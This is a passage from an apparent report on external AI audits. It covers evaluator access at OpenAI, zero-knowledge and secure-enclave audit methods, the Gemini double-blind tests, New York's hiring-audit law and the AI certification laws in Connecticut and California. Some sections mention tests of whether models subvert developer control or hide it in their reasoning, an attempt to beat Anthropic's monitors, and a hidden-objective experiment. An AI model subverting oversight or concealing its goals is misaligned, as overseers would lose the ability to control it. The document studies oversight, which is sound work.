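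Critics also object that the companies choose their evaluators. Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards and laws, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. The competence of OpenAI's chosen evaluators is hard to fault, and METR has published findings that embarrassed the companies that hosted it. But choosing the evaluators gives a company the kind of influence that METR described in May, even if the company doesn't pay them.

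Full employee access would not prove anything by itself. OpenAI's own employees have it, and evaluators are supposed to check those employees' assurances. A list of the systems that evaluators could open is therefore weak evidence of safety until they report what they tested and found. The METR researcher at Anthropic produced such a result by trying to beat the monitors. A team that spent the same weeks in meetings might have learned a great deal without producing findings that readers could use.

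### Apollo's complaint in December

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo said publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI now considered the full scope to be "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

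Apollo had planned to assess four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control
- strong tests do not provoke such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- their reasoning would give them away if they did.

If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo could assess the first claim only for the part of training it saw. A model could have picked up the behaviour at another stage, and a different model could have picked it up at any stage. Apollo's evidence would be weakest for the third claim, because records from one stage of training don't cover what models did after OpenAI's staff started using them.

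## Checking a model without being shown it

Many of the limits on embedded evaluators exist because a person who has seen a secret can repeat it. Several research groups are therefore working on audits in which no outsider sees the weights or the training data. A computer works out the answer to the auditor's question, and cryptography or special hardware gives the auditor reason to believe the answer is correct.

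### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, proposed a system called ZkAudit, which relies on two cryptographic tools.

A **commitment** works like a sealed envelope that the company hands over before it knows what the auditor will ask. It can be a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If the lender from the earlier examples changed one loan record, the hash would no longer match. Nobody can work out the records from the hash.

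A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data. A standard example uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. A colour-blind man doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to a friend, who tells him whether he swapped them. Someone who saw no difference would be right half the time, so their chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man believes that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

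ZkAudit's proofs do something similar for a calculation, without the back-and-forth. The company publishes a proof once and anyone can check it.

### How ZkAudit works

1. The company publishes a hash of each training example.
2. It takes the order in which the model will see the examples from a public source of random numbers.
3. It trains the model. For each training step, it produces a proof that the new weights follow from the old ones and the committed examples.
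4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor asks for some function of the data and weights, such as the difference between a model's approval rates for two groups.
6. The company computes the answer and publishes it with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

If the order weren't random, a dishonest trainer could arrange the examples to make the model behave differently on particular inputs, and nobody could detect it.

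Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on public datasets with two kinds of small model. One was MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, which they trained further to recognise skin diseases, flowers and cars. The other recommended films. For the full-size classifier, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The proofs require simplified arithmetic, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

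Once a company has proved its training, some audits are very cheap.

| Audit | What it asks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | Does the recommender rank this film lower than it should? | $0.42 |
| Censorship, to within 1 percentage point | The same | $10.59 |
| Copyright | Does any of 1,020 training images resemble a rights holder's work? | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How would the recommendations differ if the inputs or training settings changed? | $8,456 |

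The censorship audit estimates the film's rank from a random sample. The sample size is

ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the true rank falls outside it. With δ at 10%, this gives the 600 and 14,979 samples that the two versions used. A margin five times smaller needs 25 times as many samples, and costs about 25 times as much.

The counterfactual audit is expensive because the company has to prove the training twice, at roughly $4,200 each time. The cost of proving training also makes ZkAudit impractical for large models. Each image takes 328 seconds of computing, which costs about 12 cents at the cloud prices in the paper, so proving one pass through a billion images would cost about $117 million even for this small classifier. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expected a known technique that they had not yet implemented to cut costs by a factor of ten or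 more, but proving the training of a leading language model would still be far too expensive.

### Larger models, with a smaller claim

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works on larger models because it leaves out the proof of training. The company commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses her test texts, then proves how the committed model scores on them. This could show, for example, that a model is better at medical text than an earlier version, but not how the company improved it.

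They report proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each time is for one text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so a thousand such texts would occupy one chip for about a day and a half with the largest model. The company would also need about half an hour to make a one-time commitment to that model. The times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, run on synthetic numbers, and a complete proof for a real 13-billion-weight model could well take longer.

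For comparison, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on the real Llama-2-7B and found that it took 388 seconds to prove a single run of the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights.

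### Running the test inside a locked chip

Secure hardware can handle larger models because it runs the model normally, without producing a mathematical proof. The model runs in an enclave, a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running, a process called attestation. The company and the auditor check that hash before sending anything in. The enclave then runs the auditor's test on the company's model, releases the result and deletes the rest.

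Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for Llama-3.1-8B. It ran at under two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. They had to compress the model because memory was limited, and the compressed version scored 51% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 59% for the original. An auditor would have to decide whether a result for the compressed model was good enough evidence about the original.

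Most of that slowness came from running the model on a general-purpose processor. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, with the right settings, protected models can run almost as fast as unprotected ones. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes tests with LLaMA-2 models of up to 70 billion weights. These were tests of speed, not audits, but they suggest that model size is much less of an obstacle for enclaves than for zero-knowledge proofs.

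The disadvantage of enclaves is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, for example by timing their operations. Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating an audit on chips from several manufacturers would make the result more trustworthy, but one compromised chip would be enough to leak the model.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, would prefer evaluators to work on the company's premises, where the company keeps control of the weights. They consider this hard to arrange across borders because governments may suspect foreign evaluators of spying. For remote work, they consider enclaves the most promising way to protect each side's inputs, and they doubt that zero-knowledge proofs would scale to the largest models. They also list dangers that neither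 tool removes, such as an evaluator leaving her password in an unsecured folder. They would therefore add confidentiality agreements and training, much as courts add protective orders, as long as these don't weaken protection for whistleblowers.

### Asking approved questions from a distance

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source privacy software, has a program called PySyft that lets a researcher write a question as computer code and test it on made-up data in the same format as the company's. The company then reads the code. If the company approves it, the code runs on the real model or data, and the researcher receives only the answer. OpenMined says this allows outsiders to study a system "without directly observing or acquiring a copy" of it.

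In 2024 OpenMined combined this procedure with an enclave in a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In place of real secrets, the participants used GPT-2, which is an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The trial took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

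Approval gives the company a veto over each question. It can use the veto to block a researcher's otherwise valid request to print the training data, or to block an embarrassing question. A regulator who relied on this kind of access would need someone else to hear appeals.

### Should the company see the test?

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both the auditor and the company need privacy. They call the problem "mutual" when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The auditor may need to examine weights that the company wants to protect. The company may want to watch her work to check that she keeps to the agreed limits, but watching would reveal her test questions.

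A company that has seen the audit questions can prepare for them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only then. An AI company wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout. It could even substitute a better-behaved model.

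They criticise both ZkAudit and OpenMined's earlier approach because the company sees the whole audit. This is only partly fair to ZkAudit, because the company fixes its weights before the question arrives and so can't adapt that model to the question or swap it for another. But such a commitment would not have stopped Volkswagen, which knew the standard test in advance and had built a way to cheat it into the car. It also doesn't stop a company from training its next model on the questions, so the auditor has to keep writing new ones.

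There are also reasons to let the company watch. Outsiders can't judge the quality of a secret test, and a company that knows the auditor's method can help improve it, as Anthropic said of METR's early work. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vet auditors, that less sensitive tests could be more open, and that a company can help by giving the auditor more information about its model. Their reply seems right for tests of weapons knowledge, where the questions themselves are dangerous. It is less convincing for a lender accused of discrimination, which should be able to contest a test it failed. The auditor could give the lender the questions afterwards and write new ones for the next audit.

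### The Gemini tests of 2026

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The evaluators could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

AVERI, the think tank behind the AI Assurance Levels, ran one of the tests. Its prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test, with its own prompts on harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google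 did not see the model's responses either.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report by Google staff, the evaluators and OpenMined, acknowledges gaps in the checks. Both sides were supposed to inspect the code before it ran, except for passages that could call only harmless, pre-approved functions. Rewriting all of Google's own code to fit this rule would have taken too much work, so some of it stayed closed to inspection. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, on Google's cloud. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

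The claim that Google could not see the prompts therefore depends partly on trusting Google. The arrangement is still better than a promise not to keep records, because prompts are much less likely to end up in future training data by accident. Trask and colleagues give preventing such accidents as one of the main reasons for the project.

The evaluators had black-box access, meaning they sent prompts and read the outputs. The enclave protected their questions but did not give them deeper access to the model, although the same method could in principle run tests on a model's activations. The report describes the procedure but does not publish the model's scores. The model was small enough to run on one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues name this kind of setup as the next step. They now consider legal agreements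 and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

More trials are likely. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about a committed model doesn't show that customers are using that model. The procedure for the Gemini tests, for instance, has no step that compares the weights in the enclave with those behind Google's public service. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in enclaves too, so that each customer could get a signed statement that her answer came from the audited model. Using zero-knowledge proofs to verify every answer would be impractical for a chatbot if each proof took minutes. But an auditor could pose as a customer and demand proofs for a few answers chosen at random. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs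 for occasional audits and sampling for heavy traffic.

A valid proof can also establish the wrong property. Epic could have proved its accuracy figures for the sepsis alarm, and hospitals would still have bought an alarm that did much worse on their patients than those figures suggested. The cryptographic proof might even have made matters worse by making the figures look more certain. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificates are evidence about one stated property, not a broader guarantee of safety.

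The problem is worse when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, as in the hidden-objective experiment. With ZkAudit she has to turn each hunch into a function and wait for the company to compute it. This gives her much less than white-box access, which lets her explore the model.

A hash shows that nobody has changed the training records since the commitment, but it doesn't show that the records were true. If the lender had recorded some repaid loans as defaults, ZkAudit would still prove that the lender trained the model faithfully on those records. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that their system doesn't protect against manipulated data, and that a full audit needs other tools to check where the data came from and how the company prepared them. The copyright audit also relies on a program to measure similarity, so a photographer could get a valid proof that no training image resembles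 hers even when a person would see the resemblance at once.

### Which trade secret objections remain

With these tools, nobody outside the company reads the weights or the data, which addresses the objection that an auditor might copy trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have less reason to bar evaluators from working for both. A company like xAI could also prove some facts about its datasets without naming them.

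These methods offer less protection to a company whose secret is the model's design. ZkAudit and zkLLMPoT both require the architecture to be public, and Bucknall and colleagues note that better architectures are part of why developers need less and less computing power for the same performance. Enclaves can hide more of the design, but as the Gemini tests showed, the auditor may then have to trust code she can't inspect.

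The answers can also reveal information. One figure about a training set is usually harmless, but a rival could learn a lot from thousands of them. Tlaie and Farrell suggest adding a little random noise to published results, which protects individual records but makes the results somewhat less accurate.

In the earlier calculation for the hospital alarm, the risk of a leak accounted for $50,000 of the cost of a deeper audit. If an enclave removed that risk at no extra cost, the audit would break even with about $1.3 million at stake instead of $3 million. But this assumes that the auditor finds as much as she would with direct access to the weights. If the enclave's restrictions halved her added chance of finding a fault, from 30 percentage points to 15, the break-even point would rise to about $2.7 million.

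## New York's hiring law: a shallow audit that few employers published

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, has required employers to commission a yearly audit of some hiring software for bias by race and sex. The auditor only has to compare how often applicants from different groups get through, so the vendor can keep the model and its code secret. The law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, and researchers have closely studied how employers responded.

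### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or recommendation about people applying for a job or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

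Whether the law applies therefore depends on the employer's procedures. Suppose two companies rent the same CV-scoring tool and each give its score 40% of the weight. One splits the rest equally between an interview and a written test, so the score is the largest factor and the company needs an audit. The other gives the remaining 60% to the interview, so it doesn't need an audit.

An employer that needs an audit chooses and pays the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. The employer then posts a summary of the audit on its website and tells applicants that it uses the tool. The vendor has no duties under the law, mainly because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that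 the law doesn't say whether each tool, job advert or applicant counts as a separate violation.

New York's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will impose far more requirements on CV-screening tools but won't require an outside audit before they are sold.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

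(share of a group that the tool selects) ÷ (share of the most-selected group that it selects).

If the tool selects 40 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio for women is 0.75. People usually compare this ratio with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. Under that rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and a higher ratio doesn't rule it out.

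In this example the tool misses the 0.8 mark by two women, since selecting 32 would have been enough. The gap could easily be luck, because a tool that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. An auditor would need about 900 applicants of each sex to detect such a gap reliably, by the sample-size formula used earlier for the lender. With 2,000 of each and the same selection rates, luck would be a very poor explanation for the gap, but the ratio would still be 0.75.

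For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, a perfect result. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144* that the median measure can't reliably detect bias, for similar reasons. They worked at Holistic AI, which later carried out many of the audits.

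### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure validity, meaning whether the tool selects people who are good at the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, but it would usually score close to 1 in a large sample.

The audit doesn't show why a gap exists either. The tool might penalise career breaks, or the job advert might have attracted fewer women with a qualification the job really needs. Testing paired CVs, as the authority did in the EU example, would help to tell these explanations apart, but the law doesn't require it. The required audit also leaves out age and disability.

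Applicants who don't state their race or sex can also change the ratio. Suppose another 100 people in the example applied without giving their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 30 out of 300, or 10%, and the ratio would fall to 0.5. If the tool selected them all, the women's rate would be 43%, more than double the men's.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this calculation on real results. From July 2023 to early November 2024, they collected every audit they could find, 116 in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Where an audit gave the number missing, they worked out how low each ratio could be, and 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumes all the missing people belong to one group, which is unlikely. When they assumed the same mix as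 among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%, so the ratios are still very uncertain, even though employers report them to two decimal places.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. In this invented example, pooling hides a serious problem at the smaller company.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
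| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 220 of 1,100 | 205 of 1,100 | 0.93 |

Employer B could post the 0.93. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for such small groups are statistically unstable. But Wright and colleagues found that this exclusion removed 20% of the ratios in the reports they read, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

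### Even this audit ran into secrecy

Auditors had trouble getting the table of outcomes, even though an audit that needs only that table should be easy to reconcile with trade secrets. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some said that vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and that non-disclosure agreements got in the way. One auditor called vendor cooperation one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often has the data, and the law gives the auditor no right to demand it.

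The interviews also suggest that an audit could easily go wrong after the auditor received the data. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could pick the rows that gave "stellar results". Others said that auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules forbid it. One client with no data on sex assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is split roughly that way. Some employers treated another department of their own company as the independent auditor.

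If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data. About 16% of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection did so. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so that audit didn't measure how the hiring tool scores applicants.

### How many employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (5%) had posted a report.

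The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, so 5% may be too high. Gerchick and colleagues' longer search found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Neither figure shows how many employers broke the law. A company without an audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

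Only 2% to 4% of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8 (the paper gives two figures). But auditors told Groves's team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that mark, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report with low ratios before the student search began.

This looks like selective publication, but in 53% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so a low ratio doesn't stop every employer or vendor from posting an audit. The two findings are compatible because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, for each race, each sex and each combination, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall, and some will be due to chance in small groups.

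### Why silence is cheaper

It probably stops many, though. An employer with a low ratio has to post evidence that a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use against it. Suppose its lawyers think publishing adds a 10% chance of a case costing $1 million. Publishing then has an expected cost of $100,000. If the employer doesn't publish and the city has a 2% chance of catching it, the expected cost is about $11,000, even at the maximum fine of $547,500. The chance of that fine would have to rise above 18% before not publishing cost more on average.

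Those probabilities are invented, and a fine for every applicant would change the answer. But the 2% may be too high for the law's early years. Enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement actions.

An employer that expects a bad result is even better off not commissioning the audit, because then no damaging document exists. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 has much less to lose by publishing.

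Five of the first 19 audit reports that Groves and colleagues found came from vendors, which the law didn't require to publish anything. A favorable audit presumably helps to sell the product. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version doesn't seem to give the number of applicants in each group. So companies will voluntarily publish a shallow audit when it works as advertising, but that gives applicants little reassurance.

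### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies, found 17 possible violations where DCWP had found one, and made 13 recommendations.

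According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

DCWP promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. But DCWP protects consumers and workers of all kinds, and it is unclear how much of the new effort will go into hiring software.

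The City Council also held a hearing on AI in October 2026. *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (McDonough, 2026) describes the hearing as part of a bid to lead on regulation. So far the changes seem to concern enforcement, and the required audit appears unchanged since 2023.

### Is a cheap audit a workable start?

One auditor defended the law to Groves and colleagues as a first attempt: "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better."

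Output data works well for comparing outcomes by group. Cen and Alur's argument for output testing as a minimum applies here, and in Goyal's experiments, access to a model's internals hardly improved estimates of gaps between groups. Most of the published audits also used results from real applicants, which are better evidence than invented CVs of what a tool does in use. The law seems to have changed some behaviour as well. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. The law may have led other companies to check tools they would otherwise never have examined. An auditor described clients who first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data and later accepted that their tool had a problem.

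The claim that the audit is uniform is harder to defend. By definition, the most-selected group has a ratio of 1, the highest possible, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read contained a ratio above 1. Auditors had disagreed about which group to compare the others with. Job seekers will struggle to compare employers if auditors calculate the ratios differently.

The audit's shallowness probably did less damage than the rules around it. Even if the city had demanded the model's weights, an employer that considered itself exempt would still have published nothing. The most useful changes wouldn't require vendors to reveal their models. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by what it does, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool. They also want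 auditors to test other cut-offs besides the median and report how applicants with unknown race or sex fared.

Deeper access would help auditors find out why a ratio looks bad. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests on the model remotely without seeing its weights. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adds checks on governance and risk to the required figures, so auditors can already offer clients more than the legal minimum.

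Even with a public register, employers with bad ratios would still have to publish evidence against themselves. Wright and colleagues suggest that a safe harbour could protect those who do. That would make it less risky to publish honest results, but a safe harbour that is too generous could take away a rejected applicant's best evidence.

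## Legal protection in return for certification

Several US states have considered a safe harbour of this kind for AI safety. A company volunteers to have its model checked by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body approved by a government. If the model passes, the company is in a stronger legal position when someone sues it over an injury. Connecticut and California both passed laws on IVOs in 2026, but neither state has approved an IVO yet, and both laws offer less protection than supporters first wanted.

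The law professor Gabriel Weil criticises the idea and traces its history in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), an essay also published by the legal research institute LawAI. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University proposed that governments license competing private regulators, and the policy writer Dean Ball argued for a similar scheme. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI models less well than the companies that build them, that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and that private verifiers could update their tests faster.

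### How Connecticut's pilot will work

Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot with five steps.

1. **Approval.** An organisation applies to the state's Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve no more than five. The application describes its methods, staff, governance and policies on conflicts of interest.
2. **Standard.** The applicant lists the harms it wants to prevent. For each risk, it proposes a definition of an acceptable level, a way to measure it and a target.
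3. **Certificate.** A developer volunteers, and the IVO checks its model against those targets. After a material change, for example to the training data or the intended use, the IVO must reassess the model.
4. **Legal effect.** If someone sues over personal injury or property damage, the developer can use the certificate as evidence, provided that the harm falls within the scope the state approved. It can't use the certificate in a case brought by the Attorney General or a state agency.
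5. **Withdrawal.** The IVO can suspend or revoke a certificate. The state can remove an IVO whose checks are misleading, that isn't independent, or whose certified model causes a harm that exposes a serious flaw in its methods.

A developer loses the benefit of the certificate if it acted recklessly, materially misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

Under the act, the applicant proposes what counts as safe enough, and the department accepts or refuses. In its press release on the bill, Fathom instead describes the state as setting the safety goals and the IVOs as working out the technical criteria. The department will need people who understand AI risks to judge applicants' proposals well, but it has to run the pilot "within available appropriations".

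The act doesn't set a level of access either. One IVO might only query a model while another asks for the weights and training data, and a developer worried about its trade secrets could choose the first. The department can prevent this only by refusing to approve an IVO whose methods are not thorough enough for the risks it lists. The IVO must make developers take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public", but the act doesn't specify whether that means publishing a report or just a list of names.

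Some companies would get no legal benefit from certification. An IVO can certify that a model protects people's data, but the certificate is admissible only in cases about injury or property damage, so it wouldn't help a developer whose customers sue over a privacy breach. A company whose model fails may be worse off than if it had never volunteered, because the act covers evidence of "verification or good standing" but leaves open whether an injured person could use a report that lists faults. New York's employers had a similar reason not to commission an audit.

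The pilot starts on 1 October 2027 and ends on 31 March 2031. The legislature first passed it as part of another bill, by 32 to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House, and then replaced that version with terms that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) calls "substantially similar". The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins. That is almost certainly too early to show whether certificates help in court, because an IVO would first have to win approval and certify a model, the model would have to hurt someone, and a court would have to decide the case.

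### California's retreat from a full shield

California's SB 813 offered a much bigger reward in its first version, in 2025. The developer of a certified model could have escaped liability for injuries and property damage unless it had harmed someone intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that this would also have protected businesses that used the model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

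The committee thought such a shield would discourage companies from looking for problems after certification, because harm from a problem they didn't know about couldn't count as intentional. The bill's author agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken due care until someone produced evidence to the contrary.

The final version is weaker again. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The provision makes the fact of the audit relevant, whatever its result, so an injured person could presumably use it too. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to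 publish the criteria for IVOs, and no company has to hire one.

Virginia has gone less far. In April it ordered a state commission to study the model.

### One lawsuit under three rules

Suppose an IVO has certified a symptom-checking app against the risk of dangerous medical advice. The app tells a woman with chest pain that she has heartburn, and a heart attack leaves her disabled. She sues the developer for negligence, so she has to prove that it was careless.

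In one version of the case, her lawyers find an email in which an engineer warned that the app often missed heart attacks in women. In the other, her only evidence is an expert's opinion that the developer should have tested the app on more women's cases.

| Effect of the certificate | With the engineer's email | With only the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Full shield (SB 813 as introduced) | The developer wins, unless she can show that it meant to cause harm | The developer wins |
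| Rebuttable presumption (SB 813 as amended in 2025) | The email overcomes the presumption, and the jury decides whether the developer was careless | The developer wins if the judge finds that the expert's opinion doesn't overcome the presumption; otherwise the jury decides |
| Evidence of care (Connecticut's pilot) | The jury weighs the certificate against the email, unless ignoring the warning was reckless, in which case the developer can't use the certificate | The jury weighs the certificate against the expert's opinion |

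The presumption in the amended bill would have changed less than its name suggests. A plaintiff has to produce evidence of carelessness in any negligence case, and in this version that evidence could be enough to defeat the presumption. The presumption would have helped developers most against plaintiffs with little evidence. With a closed model that could be most plaintiffs, since the developer holds the test results and internal messages.

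Treating the certificate only as evidence changes even less. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, told the Senate committee that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards. Connecticut's main change is probably to guarantee that the judge will let the jury hear about the certificate. The woman's lawyers will then want to know what the IVO tested and may ask for its files under a protective order like the one in the New Jersey DNA case.

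The legal protection has to be worth the cost of certification. If a developer expects to pay $4 million a year in claims that a certificate covers, and certification costs $500,000 a year, a full shield saves it a net $3.5 million a year. If the certificate counts only as evidence, it has to reduce those payments by at least 12.5% to cover its cost. A start-up that expects $400,000 a year in claims would lose money on the same certificate even if it won every case.

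These invented figures illustrate why Fathom first wanted a stronger reward, but also the damage a full shield can do. If a $1 million repair would halve the injuries, the developer with $4 million in claims would normally save $2 million a year by making it, but with a full shield the repair would save it nothing in claims. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and SB 813 as introduced seems a good example of such a system.

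### Should developers choose their certifiers?

Weil's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. An IVO that sets a high standard may lose business to a more lenient one. The Senate committee expected the same "race to the bottom".

California's final law lets IVOs charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", but no payment may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but a developer can still take next year's contract elsewhere, and an IVO will know that when it writes its report. Investigators who take no fee can still need a company's money. Stan (2026) notes in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the computing credits METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

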